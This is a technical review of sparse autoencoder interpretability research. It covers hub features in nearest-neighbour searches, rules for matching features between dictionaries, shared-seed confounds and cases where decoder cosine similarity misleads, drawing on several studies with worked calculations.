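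Features with an alignment of 0.6 or more are better candidates for hubs. Each has a cosine of at least 0.77 with PC1, so PC1 alone contributes 0.13 to 0.42 to its cosine with tiles that point the same way along PC1 and have alignments between 0.03 and 0.3. Such a feature could rank first in the neighbour lists of dozens of tiles. This might be harmless, since all these features help reconstruct the same component.

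Matches between runs provide more direct evidence. Delisle and Tan took the 50 most important features in one Pythia-1.4B SAE, found each one's best match in another, and then removed PC1 from both directions. The average cosine fell from 0.27 to 0.11. Five of the 50 had a cosine of at least 0.7 before and after, so the other 45 must have averaged at least 0.18 before and less than 0.05 after. Those 45 therefore resembled their best matches mainly through PC1, as one would expect if a common direction determined the neighbours. In GPT-2 the average fell only from 0.18 to 0.17, so PC1 contributed little to the matches there. A threshold of 0.7 would have rejected nearly all of these weak matches.

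How far PC1 could create hubs for the rest of the dictionary depends on whether ordinary features lean slightly towards the same end of it. If they lean randomly, a tile is no closer to them on average than any other feature is. The alignments are squared, so they don't show which way each feature leans, but their spread gives some evidence. About 13% of random directions have an alignment more than five times the median. The share was 15% in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 1% in Pythia-6.9B, so the alignments in those last two dictionaries are bunched more tightly around the median than random ones would be. A small component shared by most features would have this effect, although other distributions could too.

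The training objective also matters. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the activations to their GPT-2 SAEs, the 50 most important features became more reproducible, with 95% recurring instead of 6%. But the number of features with alignments between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to about 1,300, over 40% of the dictionary, and about ten features had an alignment of 0.3 or more. A feature with an alignment of 0.3 shares a cosine of 0.055 with one at 0.01, or 1.5 standard deviations of a random cosine. The special feature in the earlier example had almost the same advantage, 1.4 standard deviations. The penalty could therefore also make hubs more likely, if enough of these features lean the same way.

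In the models with the problem, removing PC1 from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the recurrence of the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5%. Recurrence for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. Tiles are about 1% of the features that fire regularly, so PC1 can't account for most of the features that fail to recur.

### Opposed pairs

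Some features fire on a large share of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10%, and found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They score each feature i by

s_i = the largest value, over all other features j, of cos(w_i, w_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

where w stands for encoder weights and d for decoder directions. Two opposite features have a cosine near −1 on both counts, so the product is near 1. (Two identical features would also score near 1, but the researchers did not find such pairs.)

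Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A score that high requires both cosines to be below −0.9, so the two decoder directions are at least 154 degrees apart. This held for GPT-2 and Gemma, and for two SAE designs.

A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Some of these pairs track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others lie almost entirely within the leading principal components of the activations. Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs learned almost no dense features, so the lines seem to come from the language model rather than from SAE training.

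In a neighbour search, both members of an opposed pair can become hubs. They lie at opposite ends of one line, and other features are closer to whichever member they lean towards. If those features are split between the two sides, centring won't remove either hub, as in the earlier example with a mean near zero. Removing them would require projecting out the line itself.

### Encoder weights and the features that dominate

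Zhang and Wang compared encoder and decoder geometry in more than 600 SAEs. A language model's activations cluster around a common mean direction. A feature whose encoder weights pointed close to that direction would fire on nearly every input, so training keeps most encoder weights almost perpendicular to it. Training does not constrain decoder directions in this way.

However, switching to encoder weights would not necessarily avoid hubs. Zhang and Wang ranked the features in each SAE by dominance, their average share of the total activation on an input, and split them into quarters. The average cosine between the encoder weights of two features was 0.056 in the most dominant quarter and 0.109 to 0.135 in the other three. The average cosine within a large set of unit vectors is the squared length of their mean, so an average of 0.12 in a single SAE would mean that its encoder weights have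 a typical cosine of about 0.35 with a common direction, far more than the 0.1 in the earlier example. Zhang and Wang's figures are averages over many SAEs, so a few SAEs with very similar encoder weights could account for much of this similarity.

They also linked every pair of active features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 and counted each feature's links. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many links as the average feature, or roughly twice as many as features in the other three quarters. Features in the most dominant quarter had more links than the average feature in 71.5% of the SAEs.

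The links are even more concentrated among the most dominant features. In SAEs with a standard ReLU encoder, 26% of the ten most dominant features took part in such pairs, and there were on average 4.7 pairs among those ten. If two or three of the ten took part in every SAE, each SAE could have at most three pairs, so the number taking part must vary, with five or more involved in some SAEs.

These are the closest published figures to neighbour counts for decoder directions. But they count links above a fixed cosine rather than appearances in nearest-neighbour lists, and an average over a quarter of the dictionary can't reveal one feature with hundreds of links. Linked features also aren't always alternatives for each other. In about 22% of the pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features fired at largely separate positions, and in another 15%, one feature's positions were mostly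 contained in the other's.

### Why a hub can look isolated

A hub can lie in an almost empty region as well as a crowded one, because it only needs to be closer to other features than they are to each other, even if all of these distances are large.

In 100 dimensions, the normally distributed points described earlier lie about 10 units from the centre and about 14 units from each other. The region around the centre is so nearly empty that a point placed there has no neighbour within 8 units, yet that point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point.

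A decoder direction can also be a hub without having any close neighbours. Suppose a dictionary has the dimensions of the GPT-2 ones, and every ordinary feature has a cosine of 0.27 with a common direction and is otherwise random. Two ordinary features then have an average cosine of 0.07, and the closest ordinary neighbour of each, out of 24,576, has a cosine of about 0.2. A feature that points exactly along the common direction has a cosine of 0.27 with all of them, so it would be the nearest neighbour of almost every feature. But its own nearest neighbour is 74 degrees away. A researcher who counted neighbours above a cosine of 0.4 would find none and might set the feature aside as unrelated to anything.

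Measuring density by the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour gives the opposite impression. The same feature would appear to lie in the densest part of the dictionary, because its similarity to its tenth neighbour is 0.27, while the figure for every other feature is below 0.2. Both measures are valid, but readers need to know the scale of a density map before they can use it to look for hubs.

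### Clusters

Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire in the same documents also have similar decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents through an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of features, they counted how often both fired in the same 256-token block. They then clustered the features twice, once by these counts and once by decoder cosine.

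The overlap between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. In a second test, a classifier trained to predict a feature's co-firing cluster from its decoder direction beat one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. When the features were split into two clusters, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text.

Hubs are unlikely to have produced this agreement. The co-firing counts don't use decoder directions, so a hub that drew unrelated features into the cosine-based clusters would weaken the match. Hubs could still have produced the agreement if very frequent features are hubs by cosine and also fire alongside everything else, because they could then affect both clusterings in the same way.

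Spectral clustering also offers some protection against hubs. The standard software that Li and colleagues used divides each similarity by the square root of the product of the two features' total similarities, which reduces the weight of links to any feature that is slightly similar to everything.

The same researchers also saw the effect of a common direction while looking for groups of four features that form a parallelogram, as the vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to. They found mostly noise at first, so they examined the model's own activations for single words. The leading direction in those activations tracked word length, which made "Switzerland" look unlike "Austria" for reasons unrelated to meaning. Projecting out such directions made the parallelograms much clearer. To decide which directions were irrelevant, they needed groups of word pairs with a known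 relation, such as countries and their capitals, which a researcher with an unlabelled dictionary doesn't have.

HDBSCAN, a widely used clustering algorithm, takes local density into account in a different way. It gives each point a core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and replaces the distance between two points by

max(core(a), core(b), distance(a, b))

HDBSCAN never treats a feature as closer to another than its own core distance. Its k nearest neighbours therefore all count as equally distant, unless their own core distances are larger, and a hub has no advantage from being slightly closer than the rest. Isolated features join the others late, and HDBSCAN often labels them as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster.

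The protection is only partial, as the earlier example with features A, B, C, D and H shows. H has a cosine of 0.30 with each of the others, and the natural pairs A–B and C–D each have a cosine of 0.28. With k = 2, the adjusted distance from A is 1.20 to both H and B, so H no longer ranks first alone in any feature's neighbour list. But H is also 1.20 from C and D, so it still connects the two unrelated pairs. All five features join at 1.20, whereas without H the pairs would stay apart until 1.38.

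UMAP, which Bricken and colleagues used to draw maps of their features, rescales distances more explicitly. It gives the link from a to each of its k nearest neighbours b a weight of

exp(−(distance(a, b) − ρ_a) / σ_a)

where ρ_a is the distance from a to its nearest neighbour and σ_a sets the scale for the neighbourhood of a. Features in sparse regions thus get links as strong as those in dense ones. If the two features give their link weights p and q, UMAP combines them as p + q − pq. A nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, which makes the combined weight 1 whatever the other side contributes. So a hub keeps a full-strength link to every feature that has it as its nearest neighbour. UMAP evens out differences in density, but unlike local scaling it doesn't make a popular feature harder to reach.

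Nearest-neighbour distances are also a common basis for estimating intrinsic dimension, which correlates with hubness across data sets. One estimator, TwoNN, takes the ratio of each point's second-nearest distance to its nearest and computes

dimension ≈ 1 / average of ln(second distance / nearest distance)

In high dimensions the two distances are nearly equal, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Near-duplicates can lower the estimate. A feature with one neighbour at a cosine of 0.97 and the next at 0.3 has a distance ratio of 4.8, whose logarithm is 1.6. If 1% of a dictionary's features were like this, an estimate that would otherwise be 50 would fall to 28. The few dozen dead neighbours in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 262,000 would barely matter, but the duplicates in the Inception-v1 dictionary could. Someone who wants to predict hubness from intrinsic dimension should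 therefore remove dead and duplicated features first.

### The missing count

No published study appears to report the distribution of k-occurrences for a trained SAE dictionary, so the evidence for hubs is indirect. Feature directions are distributed unevenly enough to allow hubs, and some features have large components along directions that others may share. But many features have neighbours far closer than a weak hub could be, so a weak hub would not top their neighbour lists.

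For matches between dictionaries, the closest thing to a measurement of hubness is a small by-product of Delisle and Tan's experiments. They took five important features at a time from one SAE, matched each to the closest of the 50 most important features in another, and recorded how often two of the five got the same match. Across GPT-2 and two Pythia models, this happened about 5 times in 90 matches, compared with about 3.5 expected if all 50 candidates were equally likely. Four of the five repeats came from Pythia-1.4B, the same model in which PC1 accounted for most of the similarity. This is suggestive, but the numbers are far too small to establish anything, and a search among 50 candidates is weak evidence about a search among thousands.

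Michaud and colleagues nearly made the full count for k = 1. To draw their histograms, they had to find each feature's nearest neighbour and the cosine between them, so they would only have needed to also record which feature the neighbour was.

Two baselines would make the result easier to interpret. A random dictionary of the same size would give the counts expected by chance, and the SAEs trained on the random copy of SmolLM2-135M would show how much comes from SAE training alone. One could then remove dead features, project out the leading directions and count again. If removing a single direction eliminated the largest counts, that direction probably caused them. Any large counts that remained could belong to broad features that really are related to many others.

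## Matching features between dictionaries: best match against one-to-one match

The k-occurrence counts are missing, but studies that matched dictionaries under more than one rule provide indirect evidence about hubs. A hub can be the counterpart of hundreds of features under best match, but of only one under one-to-one match. If the result hardly changes between the two rules, hubs probably did not produce it.

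### Three rules

The simplest rule is best match, which pairs each feature of dictionary A with the feature of dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it. Each match is made independently, so a thousand features of A can be matched to the same feature of B. Matching B to A can also give a different share of matched features than matching A to B.

One-to-one assignment uses each feature at most once and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features have too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one by adding features one at a time. If a new feature's best option is already taken, the algorithm checks whether reassigning the feature that holds it, and perhaps others in turn, gives a higher total than giving the new feature its next-best option. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube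 of the width, while best match needs only one pass through the table of cosines. When the dictionaries have the same width, every feature gets a partner, however poor the match, so researchers apply a threshold afterwards. A faster greedy version pairs the two features with the highest cosine in the whole table, sets both aside and repeats.

The third rule, mutual nearest neighbours, matches two features only if each is the other's best match. All other features stay unmatched.

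An invented example shows how the rules differ. Dictionary A has features P, Q and R, and dictionary B has features H, S and T.

| Cosine | H | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Under best match, P, Q and R all match H. One-to-one assignment pairs P with H, Q with S and R with T, for a total of 1.35. Only P and H are mutual nearest neighbours, because S's best match is Q but Q's best match is H.

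With a threshold of 0.7, all three rules give one match, P with H. With a threshold of 0.25, best match gives three matches, one-to-one assignment gives two and mutual nearest neighbours gives one. The average cosine is only slightly lower under one-to-one assignment (0.45) than under best match (0.50), even though H is the best match for every feature being matched.

At any threshold, mutual nearest neighbours can't give more matches than the greedy rule. The greedy rule matches every mutual pair, since neither feature has a more similar partner to be matched with first. It can't give more matches than best match, because any feature with a partner above the threshold also has a best match above it. The Hungarian algorithm, however, can break up a mutual pair to raise the total similarity. Suppose features A and B have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature X in the other dictionary, and 0.8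 and 0 with feature Y. The algorithm matches A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6, because matching A with X and B with Y would total only 0.9.

### What a change of rule can detect

Suppose a hub is the best match of 500 features. A one-to-one rule gives 499 of them another counterpart, and the effect on the results depends on what the researcher measures. If the researcher counts matches with a cosine above 0.7, the count falls by 499 when those features all passed the threshold with the hub and have no other counterpart above it. The count stays the same when their cosines with the hub were near the random-direction baseline, because none of them passed the threshold before.

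The average cosine is even less sensitive. In two random dictionaries of 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, a feature's best and second-best matches differ in cosine by about 0.01. Moving 499 features to their second-best matches would lower the dictionary's average by about 0.00015. A hub among weak matches would therefore be almost undetectable from the average but obvious in a list of each feature's counterpart.

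Features can also share a nearest neighbour by chance, even without hubs. If two unrelated dictionaries A and B have equal width, about 37% of the features in B would not be the nearest neighbour of any feature in A, as within a single random dictionary. A one-to-one match has to use those features too, so it would pair at least 37% of the features in A with something other than their nearest neighbour.

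### Agreement above a threshold of 0.7

Paulo and Belrose made the first of these comparisons in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting values. They ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on encoder weights and decoder directions, and called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this definition, 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

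Replacing one-to-one matching with best match left the fraction of shared features on Pythia-160M essentially unchanged. Where best match found a higher cosine for a feature, the Hungarian algorithm had assigned that counterpart to another feature. A hub would cause such collisions, but they were a small minority. Under both rules, average similarity between runs fell as the dictionary grew wider or more features fired at once, and rose with longer training. Best match gave slightly higher averages throughout.

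In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting values. They measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs with a cosine of at least 0.7. When they compared best match with one-to-one match by the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

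This overlap limits how much hubs could have inflated the number of matches. Every feature that passes the threshold under one-to-one assignment also passes it under best match, so the overlap is the smaller set divided by the larger. One-to-one assignment therefore lost 2.2% of the matches, and the other 98% or so don't depend on features sharing a counterpart. In the paper's main setting, about 75% of features reappeared, or roughly 12,300 per comparison, and 2.2% of that is about 270. A single hub that was the best match for about 270 features could account for the whole loss, as could 270 pairs of near-duplicates, with each pair matching one feature in the other run.

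Delisle and Tan checked the features that matter most to the model's predictions across all 90 ordered pairs of ten GPT-2 SAEs. In standard SAEs, one-to-one matching changed the share of the top 50 that reappeared by less than 0.3 percentage points. This result is weaker than it looks, because only 5.5% of those features, fewer than three out of 50, passed the threshold, so there were hardly any matches to lose. Leaving the first token out of the importance ranking gave a more informative test, because it raised the share to between 70% and 80%, depending on the measure of importance. One-to-one matching then lowered the share by 0.4 to 0.7 points, or at most about a third of a feature out of 50.

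Peng and colleagues compared two rules stricter than best match. They trained SAEs of 16,384 features on vectors from two text-embedding models, using five different selections of training text, and linked features from different SAEs if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Their "maximum" rule finds the largest one-to-one matching among these links. Their "exclusive" rule keeps a link only if neither feature has any other link. Between 26% and 59% of features matched under the maximum rule and between 25% and 57% under the exclusive rule, depending on the pair of training sets.

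If a hub were linked to 50 features, best match would count 50 matches, the maximum rule one and the exclusive rule none. The gap between the maximum and exclusive rules therefore limits how many such groups there can be. Going by the ends of the ranges, the gap is one or two percentage points, or at most about 330 groups in a dictionary of 16,384 features. The gap does not limit the size of the groups, so they could contain many more features than that.

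The maximum rule protects the study's own results from hubs, since a hub can add at most one match. It also protects the finding that about 70% of features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features have matches in every larger size. Linking features by the correlation of their activations, which doesn't use decoder directions, gave a similar range across training sets, 22% to 61%.

### When a common direction can still raise matches

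The agreement between the rules is expected at a threshold of 0.7, because weak hubs like the one in the earlier example have cosines of only about 0.1 with other features.

Delisle and Tan ran a more direct test, described earlier, in which they removed the first principal component (PC1) from the matches of the 50 most important features. The table adds their results for SAEs trained with a penalty on the size of the activations.

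| Model and penalty | Average cosine, before and after | Cosine at least 0.7, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | 0.18, 0.17 | 6%, 4% |
| GPT-2, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.46 | 50%, 50% |
| GPT-2, 0.3 | 0.90, 0.83 | 96%, 88% |
| Pythia-1.4B, none | 0.27, 0.11 | 10%, 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 0.03 | 0.61, 0.45 | 46%, 42% |

In the second and fourth rows, removing PC1 lowered the average considerably without changing how many pairs passed the threshold. But with the strongest penalty on GPT-2, four of the 50 features passed only because of PC1. Such a match isn't necessarily false, since both features may help represent PC1, but it is weak evidence that they are similar in other ways.

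A direction common to many features can raise the average of best-match cosines even when no more features truly match. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work used this average to summarise how similar two SAEs were. Suppose 40% of the features in a dictionary match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.14, about the level of chance in 768 dimensions, so that the average is 0.46. If a common direction raised all the weak matches to 0.24, the average would rise to 0.52, the same increase as if the proportion of real matches had grown from 40% to 47%. One-to-one assignment wouldn't correct this, because the weakly matched features would share the common direction with whichever features they were paired with.

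The weak matches in real dictionaries are above the chance level of 0.14. In Paulo and Belrose's main comparison, features had an average cosine of 0.33 when matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave them different counterparts, and 0.72 when both gave the same one. A common direction and real partial overlap between features could each explain part of the excess over chance.

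The researchers' examples show that weakly matched features can have little in common. One feature that fires on abbreviated place names in legal citations was matched, at a similarity of 0.44, to a feature that fires on punctuation marks. Another, for definite articles and similar words in legal language, also matched a punctuation feature, at 0.27. The researchers chose examples with a good explanation on one side and a poor one on the other, so these may be worse than typical weak matches. A count of k-occurrences would show whether many features matched the same few punctuation features. If the weakly matched features behaved like random directions, one-to-one assignment would have given at least a fifth of the dictionary different counterparts, but lowered the similarity of each of those matches by only about 0.01 to 0.02. Such small drops would be hard to see in the scatter plot that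 the researchers used to compare the rules.

A feature can also fail to match even when both runs contain the information it represents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappear lie mostly in a smaller subspace, and that this subspace is similar from run to run. In a simulation, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a plane inside a 32-dimensional space. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because each run divided up the plane differently. True features crowded into a plane can easily have the same learned feature as their nearest neighbour, so shared counterparts can come from crowding in a few dimensions as well as from hubs, which need many dimensions.

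### Shared counterparts under activation correlation

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs from different language models, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. The decoder directions of two models lie in different spaces, so a cosine between them has no meaning. The researchers therefore ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This method allows several features to share a counterpart, which they found affected their results only slightly.

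They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two spaces. One measure, SVCCA, finds linear transformations that align two sets of vectors and averages the resulting correlations. Removing all pairs that shared a counterpart with another pair slightly raised the scores, which makes sense because one vector can't align equally well with several different vectors. The scores were still high with those pairs included.

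Another filter had a larger effect. It removed the many pairs involving features that fire most strongly on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or end-of-text markers, and this raised the scores considerably. In one comparison of two SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, where several features could share a counterpart, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. The reason may be that such features are natural hubs under activation correlation, since the tokens they respond to occur in nearly every passage, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

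After both filters, typically about 20% of the pairs remained. This doesn't show that hubs caused the losses, because if each feature were matched at random to one in a dictionary of the same size, about 63% of the pairs would still share a counterpart with another pair. The samples were also small, at 22,500 to 30,000 tokens in the main comparisons. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only two or three times, and could correlate strongly with any feature that happened to fire on the same tokens.

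Lan and colleagues also note that a set of feature pairs with a fairly high average correlation, such as 0.6, could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. A high average over best matches therefore doesn't guarantee that two sets of features have the same arrangement.

### Mutual nearest neighbours and pruning

In a second study, *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) took precautions against shared counterparts but didn't show how much such sharing matters. They examined how SAE features are affected by pruning a language model, which means setting some of its weights to zero so that it needs less compute to run. They defined best match, mutual nearest neighbours and greedy one-to-one matching, and chose mutual nearest neighbours as their main measure because it is the most conservative.

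Borobia and colleagues found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a mutual match, at a threshold of 0.7, in an SAE trained on the same model from different starting values. Paulo and Belrose found 42%. Hubs could contribute to the difference, since a feature whose best match is a hub usually has no mutual match. But Borobia and colleagues report only mutual rates between seeds, so readers can't compare matching rules. Training is a more likely cause, because they used 1.5 million tokens and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion and found that more training raises the overlap. The other studies also found little difference between matching rules at thresholds of 0.7.

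### When two dictionaries have the same starting values

The pruning study has another result that no matching rule can explain. For the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, 2.7% of features had a mutual match in an SAE trained from different starting values. After the researchers removed 20% of the model's weights with the Wanda method, 83.9% had a mutual match in an SAE trained on the pruned model. The SAE for the pruned model therefore resembled the original SAE far more than a second SAE for the unpruned model did.

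Borobia and colleagues take this contrast to confirm that their measurements reflect pruning rather than the variability of SAE training. But they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions. If the SAE for the pruned model also used seed 0, both SAEs may have started from the same random directions, and some features may match because training didn't move them far in either SAE.

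A short calculation shows how this could happen. Let s be a feature's starting direction, and suppose each run turns it by the same angle θ, but towards unrelated directions u₁ and u₂ that are perpendicular to s:

d₁ = cos θ · s + sin θ · u₁

d₂ = cos θ · s + sin θ · u₂

The cosine between d₁ and d₂ is then cos²θ. It is at least 0.7 if each run turns the feature by at most 33 degrees, even though the runs have learned nothing in common. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm would both accept the pair, because each feature matches its own twin and no two features share a match.

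The survival of rare features fits this explanation. When the researchers removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights by size, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Features that rarely fire receive fewer updates in training, so they would tend to stay closer to their starting directions. The pattern is reversed between SAEs with different starting values, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that reappear fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that don't. Borobia and colleagues suggest instead that frequent features are more vulnerable to pruning because they depend on weights that many features share. Matching the seed 0 SAE for the original model with the seed 1 SAE for the pruned model would help distinguish the two explanations.

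The same problem could affect work on Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection used the same random seed. They therefore suspect that the shared seed partly explains why an earlier study, which also used the Hungarian algorithm, succeeded in matching features between adjacent layers. Random directions are too lenient a baseline for dictionaries with the same initialization. Two better baselines, used together, are the cosine between each trained feature and its own initial direction, and the match rate between dictionaries with different initializations.

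It is less clear how long the features' starting values influence them. Yang (2026) proposes in *Feature Lottery?* that features take on separate directions at a particular point early in training, and that random differences in their starting values help decide which direction each one takes. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, Yang ranked features by how consistently each fired on a single part of speech. Before the directions separated, this ranking had almost no correlation with the final one (0.03), but by 5% of the way through training the correlation was 0.41, so the final ranking was partly settled early. This measure doesn't show how far the features' directions had moved, so it can't replace a comparison with the starting directions.

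Comparing SAEs trained from different starting values requires another baseline, since SAE training might produce similar features from any activations. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs the same way on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The proportion of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Matches at a threshold of 0.7 between runs on the trained model therefore depend on what that model has learned. Scores for automatically written explanations would not have revealed the difference, because features from the random model could also score highly.

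## Experiments with known answers and interventions

Nobody knows which features in a language model's SAEs truly correspond, so agreement between two matching rules doesn't show that either is right. Some researchers get around this by building artificial activations from directions they chose, then checking whether an SAE finds those directions. Others switch a feature off and measure what changes. Researchers have used both methods to find cases where decoder cosine similarity gives the wrong answer, but hubs explain few of these failures.

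### Matches that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, uses a network small enough to understand completely. The network was trained to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. It kept 22 and dropped the other 10. The researcher trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the compressed activations, then found the decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity to each of the 22 retained features. A feature counted as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90.

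The audit then tested each match by intervention. The researcher fed in inputs containing only one of the 22 features, set the matched SAE feature to zero and computed

specificity = drop in that feature's output / average change in the other outputs

A specificity near 1 means that removing the SAE feature disturbs everything about equally. Median specificity was 169 in a good SAE with 4 active features per input, and zero in a weaker one with 13. Across both SAEs, cosine similarity correlated with the logarithm of specificity at 0.657.

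In the weaker SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features had a specificity of zero because they fired on none of 500 inputs containing the feature they supposedly represented. One of the 17 had a cosine similarity of 0.92.

Decoder cosine can't show whether a feature fires, because that depends on the encoder. Even if a feature's decoder direction is exactly right, TopK sets the feature to zero whenever 13 others have higher activations.

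However, this result is weaker evidence against cosine than it sounds. The abstract describes the 17 of 22 (77%) as features that had passed the 0.90 threshold, but in SAEs of this kind only 11% of features passed it on average, which is two or three out of 22, so most of the 17 were poor matches by cosine too.

The threshold is also lenient in 8 dimensions. With 128 random directions, a feature's best match would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.81, and about 11% of features would pass 0.90 by chance. The weaker SAE did no better than chance, so its match at 0.92 could be a coincidence. In 768 dimensions, that would be practically impossible.

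A second run, which controlled the order of the arithmetic more strictly, gave quite different counts. In the weaker SAE, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold, and three of their matches never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 passed, and two of their matches never fired. The five matches that never fired had cosines from 0.986 to 0.9998, too high to be coincidences.

All five had the same cause. The small network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single direction for each line. Since an SAE's activations can't be negative, the SAE feature fired for only one member of the pair. The search ignored signs, so it matched the SAE feature to both. Keeping the signs would have made these five cosines close to −1 and ruled out the matches. A one-to-one rule would have matched one member of each pair to a different SAE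 feature and hidden the cause.

When the researcher set the SAE feature to a negative value, the missing member of the pair still appeared in the output, with specificities of 143 to 310. So a feature that is useless for detecting a property can still work well for adding it.

### Direction and firing in larger synthetic tests

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some features fire only when a broader one does, and some tend to fire together. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 features and scored direction and firing separately. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between SAE features and planted features matched one-to-one. The firing score is F1, which is 1 if an SAE feature fires exactly when its planted counterpart does and falls with every miss or false alarm.

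When the planted features varied more in how strongly they fired, the direction score rose and the firing score fell for every SAE design. Strong firings make a direction easier to learn, but weak firings are hard to tell apart from interference.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found a similar split between direction and firing scores with the same planted features. As SAEs used more active features per input, the direction score stayed high, but in most designs the firing score peaked and then declined. Choosing the number of active features by cosine similarity could therefore produce an SAE that detects its features poorly.

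No SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the known answers reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

One of Chanin's control SAEs is an extreme case of the mismatch, with the decoder directions of a trained SAE shuffled among its features. Shuffling leaves the set of directions unchanged, so the direction score and the skewness of the k-occurrences can't change either. Nearly every feature now adds the wrong direction when it fires, but no measurement of the decoder directions alone could detect this.

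### Strong effects between dissimilar features

Researchers also use decoder cosine to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Pythia-160M. Each layer of a language model adds updates to the vector it receives, including one from a component called the MLP. The researchers trained separate SAEs on the vector after layer 7, the MLP update in layer 8 and the vector after layer 8. They then looked for triples in which a "state" feature from the first SAE and an "update" feature from the second jointly predict a "target" feature in the third.

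One experiment removed the update feature's contribution in each of 262,735 candidate triples, wherever that feature fired together with the state feature. In 38,125 triples, this changed the target's activation by at least two of its standard deviations, the threshold for a strong effect. The state and update features both had a cosine below 0.7 with the target in 88.0% of these triples, and both were below 0.4 in 62.1%.

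A high cosine still predicted a strong effect. Of the 3,211 triples with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with about 14% of the rest. A search at that threshold would return mostly triples with strong effects, but it would find only 6% of all such triples.

Cosine misses so many because the target responds to the whole vector. Suppose the target fires when the total along its encoder direction exceeds 1, and the update feature contributes 0.5. If the state contributes 0.8, the total is 1.3, and removing the update stops the target from firing. If the state contributes 0.2, the total is 0.7, and the target does not fire with or without the update. The cosine between the update and the target is the same in both cases.

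Three details of the method make the 88.0% hard to interpret:

- "Strong" may be a low bar. The average feature in these SAEs fires on about 0.3% of tokens, and a feature that is almost always zero has a small standard deviation. If the researchers computed it over all tokens, a change of about 11% in the activation of a typical target would count as strong.
- The same update and target can appear in many triples with different state features, so a few pairs could account for many of the effects.
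- A cosine just below 0.4 is about 11 standard deviations above chance in 768 dimensions. Some of the missed pairs may therefore rank high by cosine even though they fail the threshold.

The results for a second model, Gemma-3-4B, suggest that ranking can work better than a threshold. Of 231,198 triples, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 that scored highest on their own measure of joint influence. Of the 12,139 strong effects, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4.

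Choosing the 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosine instead would have found 68.2% of those strong effects. Choosing by state-target cosine would have found 13.8%, hardly more than the 13.0% expected from choosing at random.

### Good scores from random directions

Standard benchmarks of SAE quality are another possible check if cosine can't confirm a match. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high benchmark score requires learned directions. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts restricted. In one version they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, in another they froze the encoder weights at theirs, and in a third they required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

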